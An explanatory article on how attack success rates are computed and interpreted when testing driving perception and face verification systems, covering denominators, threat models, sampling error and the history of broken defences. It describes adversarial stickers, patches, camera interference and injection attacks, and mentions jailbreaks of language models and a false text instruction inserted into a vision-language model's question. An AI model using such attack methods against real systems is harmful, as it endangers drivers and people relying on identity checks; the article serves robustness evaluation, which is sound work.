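# Attack success rates as evidence of robustness in driving and face verification systems

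## What an attack success rate is and which systems it is used to test

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that meet a stated success criterion. Researchers and product testers use it to describe how well a machine-learning system withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. They often test driving systems and face verification systems this way. A driving system uses cameras and other sensors to steer and brake a car, or to help a driver do so. A face verification system decides whether the person in front of a camera is who they claim to be. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) lists phone unlocking, payments and border control among the uses of face verification.

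Many of the attacks use adversarial inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defined these as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that lead a model to give a wrong answer with high confidence. The term now also covers visible changes, such as stickers on a road sign, if someone chose them to cause an error.

A network can be accurate on an ordinary test set and still fail completely against an attacker, because such sets rarely contain adversarial inputs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes these inputs as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. In its experiments on handwritten digits, random noise that made the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while much smaller changes chosen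 to cause errors led to all of them being misclassified. One network misread only 1.54% of ordinary test digits but every digit in a set altered to fool it.

Szegedy and colleagues worked on stored image files, and attacks on real objects followed about three years later. In 2016 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, photographed altered images with a phone and found that a significant fraction still caused errors. The same year Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed eyeglass frames that let a wearer escape recognition or pass for someone else. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), credits these two studies with starting the discussion of physical attacks. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017, final version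 2018), then put stickers on a real stop sign and got a classifier to label it a speed limit sign in most frames filmed from a moving car. They knew of no standard method for testing such attacks, so they proposed one that uses stationary photographs first and then a drive-by test.

Developers have reason to run such tests before deployment, because otherwise an attacker chooses when and where the system is first attacked. Older evaluations left out deliberate attacks. Sharif and colleagues pointed out that developers had traditionally evaluated face recognition on the implicit assumption of "zero-effort attackers", people who make no attempt to deceive the system. Deployment also raises the stakes for machines that move. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From bits to atoms* that a perception model that is harmless on its own can be hazardous once it is connected to actuators.

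### How a driving system turns images into motion

A driving system processes data in stages, starting with its sensors. A camera produces a stream of frames, LiDAR (laser ranging) produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, and radar measures distance and speed. In the detection stage, a neural network takes a camera frame and produces a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The tracking stage links the boxes from frame to frame, so that a pedestrian who appears in successive frames counts as one moving object. The planning stage predicts where the tracked objects will go and selects a path and a speed, which the control stage converts into steering, braking and acceleration.

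In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) review 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. They stress that every stage relies on the correctness of the stage before it, so a missed obstacle can lead to a bad prediction and then a collision. To guard against this, many vehicles combine several sensors, either by merging the raw data before detection or by reconciling the separate detections afterwards. Khan and colleagues regard the merging step as a separate target and note that few of the 48 studies attacked it.

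An error in one component can also have no effect on what the vehicle does. Eykholt and colleagues expected that a vehicle would classify only some of its frames and take a majority vote, in which case one misread frame would not change the result. A car that misses a stop sign at 40 metres and detects it at 30 may still stop in time. A component-level ASR is based on the output of one model, such as the object detector, while a system-level ASR is based on what the whole product does, such as running the stop line. The same attack can therefore have a high rate at one level and a low rate at the other.

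### How a face verification system reaches a match

Face verification compares one face with one claimed identity, while identification searches a gallery of faces to find out who someone is. In verification, a phone or a fixed camera usually captures the face first. A liveness check looks for evidence that the camera is facing a living person and not a photograph, a mask or a screen. Products differ in where they place this check, and many research tests omit it.

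A detector then locates the face, and an alignment step finds landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, rotates and scales the face to a standard position, and crops it. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) describes a typical deployed pipeline in which alignment uses five landmarks and the recognition network receives a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. Kilany and Mahfouz report that, without any attack, alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known recognition model, from 98.87% to 99.63%.

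The network converts the crop into a template, a long list of numbers that should come out similar for two photographs of the same person. The system compares the new template *u* with the enrolled template *v*, commonly by cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| |*v*|)

The score is 1 when the two templates point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If it exceeds the operating threshold, which the operator chooses, the system declares a match. A higher threshold lowers the false accept rate (FAR), which is how often the system accepts impostors who make no special effort, but raises the false reject rate (FRR), which is how often it rejects genuine users.

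### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

An ASR means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can touch and can afford.

Attacks on driving systems usually aim at hiding, which makes a real object go undetected, or appearing, which makes the system detect an object that is not there. They may also aim to have one sign read as another, or to make a tracked box drift away from its object. Attacks on face verification aim at dodging (not being matched to oneself) or impersonation (being matched to someone else). Which of these matters depends on the product. A phone lock has to withstand impersonation, while a passport office that checks whether an applicant already holds a document under another name has to catch dodging.

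Attackers also differ in how much they know about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that this is common in practice, since manufacturers rarely publish those parameters. Eykholt and colleagues argued for testing white-box attacks because an attacker might reconstruct a close approximation of a vehicle's model, and because defenders should study the strongest opponent. An attacker without such access can prepare an attack on a substitute model and then try it on the real target, which is called a transfer attack. How well this works depends heavily on the pair of models. When Szegedy and colleagues took digits altered to fool one network and tested them on five others, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%.

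An adaptive attack takes account of the defence under test. Parlayıcı and colleagues note that such attacks have broken defences that had passed their developers' own evaluations, so a test that omits them tends to make a defence look more robust than it is.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can reach. In a digital attack, the tester changes the pixel values of a stored image and gives the file to the model. In a physical attack, the attacker changes something in the world, and the image that reaches the model depends on the camera, light, distance and angle. Sharif and colleagues emphasized that someone trying to get past a face recognition camera controls only their own appearance, not the resulting file. The attacker may also aim light, sound or radio signals at the sensor. Khan and colleagues found real-world tests in only 15 of their 48 studies, and most of the rest relied on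 recorded data or simulation.

Two further terms come from face verification. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera an artefact, such as a photograph or mask, in place of a live genuine face. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera by feeding false imagery into the data path. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on object detectors in vehicles, which intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. An injection attack is different from a digital test, but both allow exact control over every pixel. Someone attacking a finished product would normally have that control only after breaking into the data path. A high ASR on stored files is therefore direct evidence about an attacker who has broken in, but much weaker evidence about someone with a printed sign.

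### The formula and its denominators

For a model that assigns labels to images, the most careful definition restricts the count to images that the model got right to begin with. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, use this form, in order to separate the effect of the attack from errors that the model makes anyway:

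ASR = (images right before the attack and wrong after it) ÷ (images right before the attack)

Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and still labels 380 of those correctly after an attack. The attack has turned 570 correct labels into wrong ones. This result can be reported as several different percentages.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 950 ÷ 1,000 | 95% |
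| ASR, over images first recognised | 570 ÷ 950 | 60% |
| The same successes, over all images | 570 ÷ 1,000 | 57% |
| Robust accuracy | 380 ÷ 1,000 | 38% |
| Total error under attack | 620 ÷ 1,000 | 62% |

Robust accuracy is the share of all images that the model still labels correctly under attack. If the 50 images that were wrong at the start simply stay wrong, the quantities obey a simple identity:

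robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

Here that is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38.

Published papers use different denominators for ASR. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of radar image recognition, uses "fooling rate" and ASR interchangeably for the rate among images the model initially classified correctly. It then averages that rate over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all samples. In the example above, the gap is only a few points because the model's clean accuracy was high. The gap widens as clean accuracy falls, and it can reverse the ranking of two models. If a second model classifies only 500 of the 1,000 images correctly and the attack makes it misclassify 150 of those, its ASR is 30%, half that of the first model, but its robust accuracy is 35%, which is worse than the first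 model's.

An attack success rate depends on the success criterion as much as on the denominator. An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the system gives the answer the attacker chose. Eykholt and colleagues put a sticker on a coffee mug to make a classifier label it "cash machine". The classifier gave that label in 71.4% of the photographs and a wrong label in all of them. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a benchmark for attacks that place a patch in the image, reports clean accuracy, robust accuracy and targeted success separately. This is sensible because robust accuracy and targeted success need not add up to 100%.

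When a test uses something other than single images, the tester also has to define one attempt, which might be a video frame, a complete approach to a junction, or one person standing in front of a camera. Whatever the unit, the rate has to be compared with a benign baseline, which is the same system's error rate in the same conditions with no attack. Eykholt and colleagues accounted for this in their formula by counting a success only if the classifier had correctly labelled the clean object from the same distance and angle.

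In face verification, the false rejection rate (FRR) is the natural baseline for dodging, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the natural baseline for impersonation. If a system accepts 20 of 1,000 ordinary impostors and 50 of 1,000 attackers, as many as 20 of those 50 acceptances might have happened without the attack. Parlayıcı and colleagues show that changing the operating threshold also moves the two attack success rates in opposite directions, because dodging succeeds when the similarity score is below the threshold and impersonation succeeds when it is above. A threshold set too low makes a system look resistant to dodging and weak against impersonation, even though the recognition network hasn't changed. Evaluators also need a rule for cases where the detector doesn't find a face. Parlayıcı and colleagues reasonably count these as successful dodges, but an impersonation attempt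 fails if the face isn't detected.

### What successes and failures prove

One genuinely successful attack proves that a weakness exists at the level the tester measured and with the access the tester had. Failed attacks don't prove that there is no weakness, because other attacks might still succeed.

This is partly because one successful attack is enough to show that a system has a weakness, whereas robustness is a claim about every attack the threat model permits, including those nobody has thought of yet, and a tester can run only a few. On any given input, the strongest permitted attack does at least as well as the one tested. Chance variation aside, the measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case rate, and the test gives no upper bound. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, makes the related point that the probability of success depends on the attack and its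 settings, so it cannot by itself measure the model's robustness.

In October 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reported on signs that Eykholt and colleagues had used to attack classifiers working on cropped images, not detectors that must find the sign in a full scene. The result was accurate for those signs and those detectors, but by December Eykholt and colleagues had extended their method and successfully attacked a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a similar reversal for physical attacks in general. One group judged in 2017 that such attacks were hard to carry out under realistic conditions, and others soon demonstrated them.

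An attack success rate (ASR) of zero may come from a strong system or a weak attack. Testing with more attacks helps, but a zero ASR still does not prove that the system is robust. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues (2019) published a checklist of common evaluation mistakes and warned that its items were "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. The only way to tell whether the system was strong or the attack was weak is to examine how hard the testers tried and what they knew about the defence.

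## What the number estimates

Suppose a tester attacks a face verification system 200 times and gets in 30 times. The attack success rate for those 200 attempts is exactly 15%. But people usually want to know how often attacks would succeed on the deployed product, or whether one product is safer than another, and for those purposes 15% is only an estimate.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains when such estimates can support a comparison. The paper is about jailbreaking, or getting a language model to comply with a request it should refuse. Most of its argument also applies to camera-based systems, though a few steps need changing.

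### The quantity behind the rate

An estimand is the real-world quantity that a measured rate is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues explain it with a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one, doctors care because of what this implies for future patients. The estimands are the survival rates in that wider population under each treatment. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would be invalid, however many patients the trial included.

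In an attack test, the threat model has to define the estimand, which is the quantity that the success rate estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues build their threat model from a criterion for success, a distribution of the goals that attackers pursue, and the conditions attackers work under, such as their knowledge and resources. The estimand is the probability of success for a goal drawn from that distribution, under those conditions. Two measured rates are comparable if their estimands are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each test measures its own estimand ("measurement validity"). Testers who only want to find an example of a failure don't need any of this.

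Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield warn in *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing* that testers usually measure a proxy for what they want to know, and that an incomplete definition of the quantity is a central source of uncertainty. Their example, from an international guide to measurement, defines the speed of sound only for dry air of a stated composition, temperature and pressure. A success rate for "printed patches against a classifier" is similarly incomplete if it doesn't specify the distance and angle.

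Attack success rates can vary widely with the camera's distance and angle. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, and took about 305 photographs of each scene. The patches made a classifier give the attacker's chosen label in 45.26% of the photographs. From less than a metre away, the rate was 62.57% almost head-on but 0.19% at angles of 45 degrees or more. The highest rate, 66.89%, came from between one and three metres at the same wide angles, which is surprising and may mean that the groups contained different mixes of objects. The overall rate therefore depends on how many photographs the testers took from each position. Had they taken photographs only from more than three metres away, the rate for the same patches would have been between 20% and 25%. For a car, the relevant mix of positions is the one its camera passes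 through as the car approaches a sign.

The parts of a jailbreaking test have rough counterparts in perception.

| Part of the test | Jailbreaking | Driving perception | Face verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A harmful request | An object to hide, invent or have misread | A person to impersonate, or a match to avoid |
| Source of chance variation | The model's random choice of words | Light, distance, angle, camera noise | Light, pose, camera noise |
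| Who or what decides success | A person or a second model reads the reply | A rule compares detections with real objects | The similarity threshold, or the product's decision |
| How a "success" can mislead | The reply is harmless | The error does not change the driving | The same error occurs with no attack |

Language models and detectors differ most in chance variation. A language model can reply differently to the same request each time. A detector normally gives the same output for the same stored file, so repeating a digital test adds no information. Repeating a physical test does add information, because no two photographs are identical.

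### When a test measures something else

A test can aim to estimate a sensible quantity and still estimate it inaccurately. Many researchers avoid printing patches by pasting them digitally into photographs, with some rotation and scaling. Yuan and Zhang compared this shortcut with their printed patches. Its overall success rate was 51.72%, fairly close to the real rate of 45.26%. For close views at wide angles, however, it gave 59.85% when the real rate was 0.19%, because the pasted pattern stayed readable in views where a flat print would not. Their own method, which renders the patch inside a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, came much closer overall, at 45.96%, but for nearly head-on views from beyond three metres it gave 42.17% when the real rate was 24.70%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an overall rate, so an accurate overall rate is weak evidence that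 a method is accurate for any particular set of views.

Mistakes in deciding which attacks succeeded also distort the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues express this with a simple formula, in which α is the true probability of success:

expected ASR = (share of real successes recognised × α) + (share of failures wrongly counted × (1 − α))

In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the expected attack success rates are 60% and 46%, so equal overall accuracy does not make the comparison fair. These figures imply that on one system the judge correctly counts 90% of the real successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, while on the other the shares are 76% and 16%.

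This problem is often small for face verification products, because they output a decision themselves. Attacks on object detectors are harder to score. *BadDet+* (2026), a study of attacks planted during a detector's training, criticises earlier work for counting a success whenever the detector gave an object the attacker's label. Detectors can draw several boxes around one object, so the correct label may also be present. If a detector reports both "stop sign" and "speed limit", the car may well stop.

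### One try or many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Hence:

probability of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 1% chance per attempt and 392 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

A published comparison, later criticised by Chouldechova and colleagues, reported 89% success for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. It generated 392 replies to each request for its own jailbreak and in effect counted a success if any of them succeeded, but generated only one reply per request for the rival. Both rates may be accurate, but they estimate different quantities, so the gap between them is not evidence that one method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified requests to one model 50 times each,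 at a setting that made its replies highly variable, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best specialised jailbreak in another group's study had reached 88% on that model, with a somewhat different judge. Repeated attempts may therefore explain much of the success that seemed to come from sophisticated methods.

The right value of *k* depends on the product. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* distinguishes an attempt from a transaction, which may allow several attempts. If a system allows three attempts, an impostor needs to match on only one. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the impostor has a 27.1% chance of getting in per transaction.

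On the road, the attacker and the driver can have different values of *k*. An altered sign that affects one passing car in a thousand has about a 63% chance of affecting at least one of the next thousand cars, though each driver's risk on a single pass is still 0.1%. An attacker who wants to cause any crash cares about the 63%, and so should a road authority, but a buyer comparing two cars may reasonably care more about the 0.1%.

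Attempts on the same target are rarely independent, because some targets are easier than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works out the consequences for language models' repeated attempts at the same problems, and the same algebra applies to faces or signs. Every case in the table below has an average success rate of 1% per attempt, but the cases differ in how that rate varies between targets.

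| Chance of success on each target | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every target | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| Spread evenly between 0% and 2% | 1% | 9.4% | 36.9% | 87.3% |
| 100% for one target in a hundred, 0% for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of attacker. One picks a new target at random for every attempt and faces the average chance of success each time, so the simple formula holds. The other keeps trying the same target and does worse on average, because repeated failure is a sign that the target is hard. If a printed photograph fails to unlock a phone ten times, the same photograph will probably fail on the eleventh try too.

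Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may learn from each failure and adjust. The product may also lock after a few failures, which caps *k*. A tester who wants the success rate over five attempts should therefore make five attempts on each target and count the targets where at least one succeeds, instead of measuring one attempt and applying the formula.

### Sampling error and the rule of three

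Even a well-defined test gives a slightly different result each time. For a success rate *r* from *n* independent trials, the usual approximate 95% margin is:

± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

For 30 successes in 200 attempts, this gives 15% plus or minus about 5 points.

The approximation fails when no attack succeeds, since it then gives a margin of zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. If the true rate is π, the probability of seeing no events in *n* independent trials is (1 − π)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of π at which this probability falls to 5%:

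(1 − π)^*n* = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small, an approximation known as the "rule of three".

| Independent trials, no successes | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

Drug safety researchers rely on the rule heavily, and two of their cautions are useful here. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before reading anything into an absence of events. For an attack test, the corresponding question is how good the attacks were, because the rule limits only the success rate of the attack that the tester ran. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies within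 subgroups. If 300 attacks on a car's camera all fail but only 30 of them took place at night, the upper limit is about 1% overall and 9.5% at night. (The number of trials to plan for is a matter of test design, which comes later.)

### Why frames and repeat attempts are not independent trials

All of these limits require independent trials. The international standard for biometric performance testing (ISO/IEC, 2006) puts the rule of three under a heading that assumes "independent identically distributed comparisons". Video frames are not independent. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the same sign from almost the same place in the same light, so if the attack works in one it will probably work in the other.

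In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) displayed photographs of 50 people on a laptop screen and recorded each with a phone, once normally and once with a radio transmitter disturbing the phone's camera. Each clip had 240 frames, for a total of 12,000 frames per condition. They used seven face recognition models to compare frames from the same clip, and counted how often a model failed to match a person to themselves. VeriLook, the one commercial product, made no such errors on the normal clips. Under interference, it failed on 11 of the 50 people (22%), and on every frame of those 11 clips.

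For VeriLook, 240 frames gave no more information than one frame about whether the interference worked on a given person. Fitzsimmons and Czajka estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing half the frames from the same clips, which gave a spread of 0.0 for VeriLook. That spread is correct for the 50 people tested, but for a new group of people, 11 failures in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 35%.

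Survey statisticians adjust for this kind of clustering with an effective sample size. If each cluster contains *m* observations with correlation ρ between them, then:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 12,000 frames in clips of 240, a correlation of only 0.1 between frames in the same clip reduces the effective number of frames to about 480. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 100, and complete correlation to 50. If an attack failed on all 12,000 frames, treating them as independent would give an upper limit of 0.025% on its success rate, while treating the 50 people as the trials would give 5.8%.

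Repeated attempts on one person cause the same problem. Suppose a tester successfully impersonates one vulnerable person 100 times and fails ten times on each of ten other people. The attack succeeds in 50% of attempts but on 9% of people. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* recommends averaging error rates over users, because averaging over attempts gives too much weight to the users who make the most attempts.

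Pairs of faces also provide less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. Fitzsimmons and Czajka set their match thresholds using all 1,225 possible pairs of their 50 people, so the threshold for a 0.1% false match rate depends on roughly one pair. The pairs are not independent, because each person appears in 49 of them. Even if they were independent and none matched, the upper limit on the false match rate would be 0.24%.

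The share of frames in which an attack works is still a fair description of one drive past one sign, and it may help predict whether the car reacts. But estimating how often approaches to such signs go wrong requires many approaches, preferably with different signs, cars, roads and weather.

### The average attack and the worst attack

Testers who try several attacks must also decide how to combine the results. Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026), in *REDPHYS*, ran 12 digital attack methods against 13 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The 832 questions covered driving, robotic manipulation and other physical tasks. Results for two of the models show how much that decision matters.

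| | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Seed-2.0-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average ASR over the 12 attacks | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| Highest ASR of any single attack | 64.3% | 53.7% |
| Highest ASR among attacks that alter only the image | 54.5% | 53.7% |

On average, the two models are indistinguishable. Lou and colleagues ran each attack once per question and gave no error bars, but with 832 questions the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 3.4 points either way. The worst case depends on what the attacker can change. The Qwen model does clearly worse against the strongest attack, which adds a false instruction to the text of the question and so requires access to that text. If the attacker can only alter the image, the two models are again about equal.

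The average success rate estimates how often an attacker would succeed by picking methods at random from the tester's list. Few real attackers do that, and adding a weak attack to the list lowers the average without making the system any safer. The average is more useful for describing how a system responds to a range of methods. The highest single rate estimates how often an attacker would succeed by knowing which method on the list works best and using it on every target. This is closer to what a security evaluator needs, but it is still only a lower bound on the worst case.

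An attacker who can choose a different method for each target may succeed more often than the best single attack. If one attack works on half the faces in a test and another works on the other half, the average and the highest single rate are both 50%, but this attacker succeeds every time. To measure this attacker's success rate, the tester has to count the targets on which at least one attack worked.

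Picking the attack that scored best also overstates its success rate. Suppose twenty attacks each have a true success rate of 10%, and the tester tries each one 50 times. The best score will typically be around 18% by luck alone. To avoid this, the tester can choose the best attack on one set of targets and measure it on a fresh set.

### What counts as a success

Lou and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success, including those the model would have got wrong without the attack. Across the 13 models, the average error rate with no attack was 32.9%. One method, which changes only small regions of the image, had an average ASR of 33.0%. It therefore had almost no effect on the overall error rate, though a reader who saw only the ASR might think the attack worked a third of the time. Yuan and Zhang avoid this problem by reporting "attack gain", the ASR minus the benign baseline, for attacks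 where ordinary failures could be counted as successes.

Attacks with similar ASRs can also differ under another criterion. In a smaller check on one model with 400 questions, Lou and colleagues measured how much more often the model chose the attacker's intended answer than it did with no attack. The false text instruction and the strongest image attack had almost the same ASR, at 55.0% and 55.2%, but the text instruction raised the rate of intended answers by 29.4 points and the image attack raised it by 15.9. The two attacks caused errors about equally often, but the text instruction gave the attacker much more control over which error the model made.

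Fitzsimmons and Czajka use a looser criterion in their interference study, counting a person as successfully attacked if the model's error rate for that person rises at all. Even if interference had no effect, small random differences between clips would make the error rate rise for some people and fall for others, so a success rate near 50% could be due to chance alone. For GhostFaceNet, a small model designed for phones, they report 54% success at a false match rate of 1%, although the model's average error rate fell from 7.6% to 7.1%.

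The interference had a large effect on some other models. It raised the error rate of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, from 0.06% to 98.3% at the same false match rate. The reported success rate for DINOv3 is only 86%, which cannot be right by the study's own definition. If errors did not increase for 14% of the people, the average error rate could hardly exceed 86%. Two larger face models made no errors with or without interference. The error rates before and after the attack are much better evidence here than the success rate.

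For driving, some researchers have tried to build safety into the criterion for a successful attack. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) counts a pedestrian as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the person, since a detector that finds part of someone may still prevent a collision. It scores whole images instead of individual objects because one undetected pedestrian is enough to be dangerous. This criterion is more demanding than a drop in average detection accuracy, but it still measures the detector alone rather than the whole driving system.

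A wrong answer may also be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activity from an earlier jailbreaking study. They found that complying with only one would clearly have broken the provider's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category.

Lou and colleagues made a comparable check on their 174 driving and manipulation questions. Annotators judged whether each answer would be unsafe if a machine acted on it, without knowing which answer was correct and which was the attacker's target. They judged 50.6% of the target answers unsafe, compared with 5.7% of the correct ones. Of the 65 driving targets, they judged 73.8% unsafe, with a margin of roughly ten percentage points either way.

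So the attackers' goals were often dangerous, particularly in driving, but about half were not. Multiplying these percentages by the ASR would not give the rate of dangerous errors. The annotators judged the answers the attackers were aiming for, but the ASR counts every wrong answer, and the model may have given a different one that was more or less dangerous.

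## Tests of a single vision model, on stored images and with printed signs

In the simplest attack tests, testers give one vision model altered image files or put a printed sign or patch in front of a camera. Both kinds of test target a single component, so neither measures whether a failure would change how a car drives.

### The worst case within a limit

Digital tests try to estimate a precisely defined quantity. The tester sets a limit, ε (epsilon), on how much an attacker may change an image. For each image, the definition takes the permitted change that does the most damage, then averages the damage over all images:

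worst-case loss = average over images of [maximum of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) over all changes δ no larger than ε]

Here *x* is the image, *y* is its correct label, *f* is the model, and *L* is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the worst-case loss is the share of images on which at least one permitted change causes an error. The true robust accuracy is 1 minus that share.

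Researchers often use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a limit of 8/255. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each by up to 8.

Testers can't check every permitted change to an image. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 colour values, and with up to 17 options for each, one photograph has as many as 10^3,780 permitted versions. Random sampling can miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Testers therefore run an attack, which is a directed search for a damaging change, though it can fail to find one that exists.

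A missed change always makes the model look better than it is, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. A certified defence supplies a lower limit, because it comes with a mathematical proof, for particular images, that no permitted change can alter the answer. For the same model, images and limit:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack tried

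Suppose a model answers 550 of 1,000 images correctly under the strongest attack available, and has proofs of a correct answer for 400 of them. Its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%. The other 150 images may be safe without a proof, or vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried. (Some certification methods are probabilistic, so their lower limit holds with high confidence, not certainty.)

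The two kinds of result also need different evidence to refute them. Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a developer who reports 55% accuracy under attack has already admitted many failures, so one more adversarial image does not refute that figure. But a single counterexample within the certified limit is enough to refute a certificate for a particular image.

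Jung and Szyller also show that an average success rate can hide a group of images on which nearly every attack works. They deliberately mislabelled 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing ones that were probably close to the border between two categories, and trained a model with a standard defence. An ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of the images the model classified correctly. On the mislabelled images whose wrong label the model had learned, a change within the same size limit brought back the original label 91.10% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the rest of the training data pulls the model towards the original label anyway, but the average still gave no sign of how vulnerable these images were.

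*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that one common type of certified defence needs a lot of computing power, and that its guarantee typically doesn't cover even some changes people can't see. A limit on the size of changes is also a poor model of many real attacks, since a sticker, for example, alters a few pixels by a large amount. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* defends the limit as a minimum standard, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, though passing is no evidence that it would withstand a sticker.

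### How weak attacks made defences look strong

For several years, researchers reported high robust accuracy for new defences after testing them against existing attacks, and other researchers then broke those defences. Many of the original tests overestimated robustness for the same reason. The usual white-box attacks rely on gradients, which indicate how the model's loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel. A defence can make the gradients useless, so that these attacks fail even though the model is no harder to fool.

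Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper claimed robustness against a white-box attacker. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker. Four of the seven, when tested without another defence added, had 0% accuracy under the new attacks.

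One of the other two was adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked images with the correct labels. The trained model kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at almost exactly the 8/255 limit, and the new tests did not contradict its developers' claims.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test has used a weak attack:

- An attacker with no access to the model does better than one with full access, who could have used the same method.
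- Random trial and error finds errors that a directed search missed.
- Raising the limit on changes does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit at all still fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.

An evaluator can check for all four without knowing why the defence appears to work.

The 2019 checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* turned such lessons into general advice. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises three of its main demands: use adaptive attacks, use several different kinds of attack, and check that each search has run long enough to settle on a result. The checklist calls resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence a bare minimum, since a developer can't count on keeping the design secret.

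Even an adaptive attack can be too weak to expose a defence's flaws. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke all of them, although several of the developers had already tried adaptive attacks. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner had evaded all ten of the detection methods they examined. Across these two studies and the 2018 study, researchers broke 30 of 32 defences at least in part.

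That proportion doesn't apply to all defences, because researchers may prefer to examine the ones they expect to break. The 2018 study is the least affected by this bias, as it covered nearly every defence of its type from one conference. There is also a bias in the other direction. Outsiders can't easily test a defence without working code, so some defences may remain unbroken simply because nobody else has got them to run. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, collected 211 varied defence papers with public code and could run the code for only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software or missing instructions.

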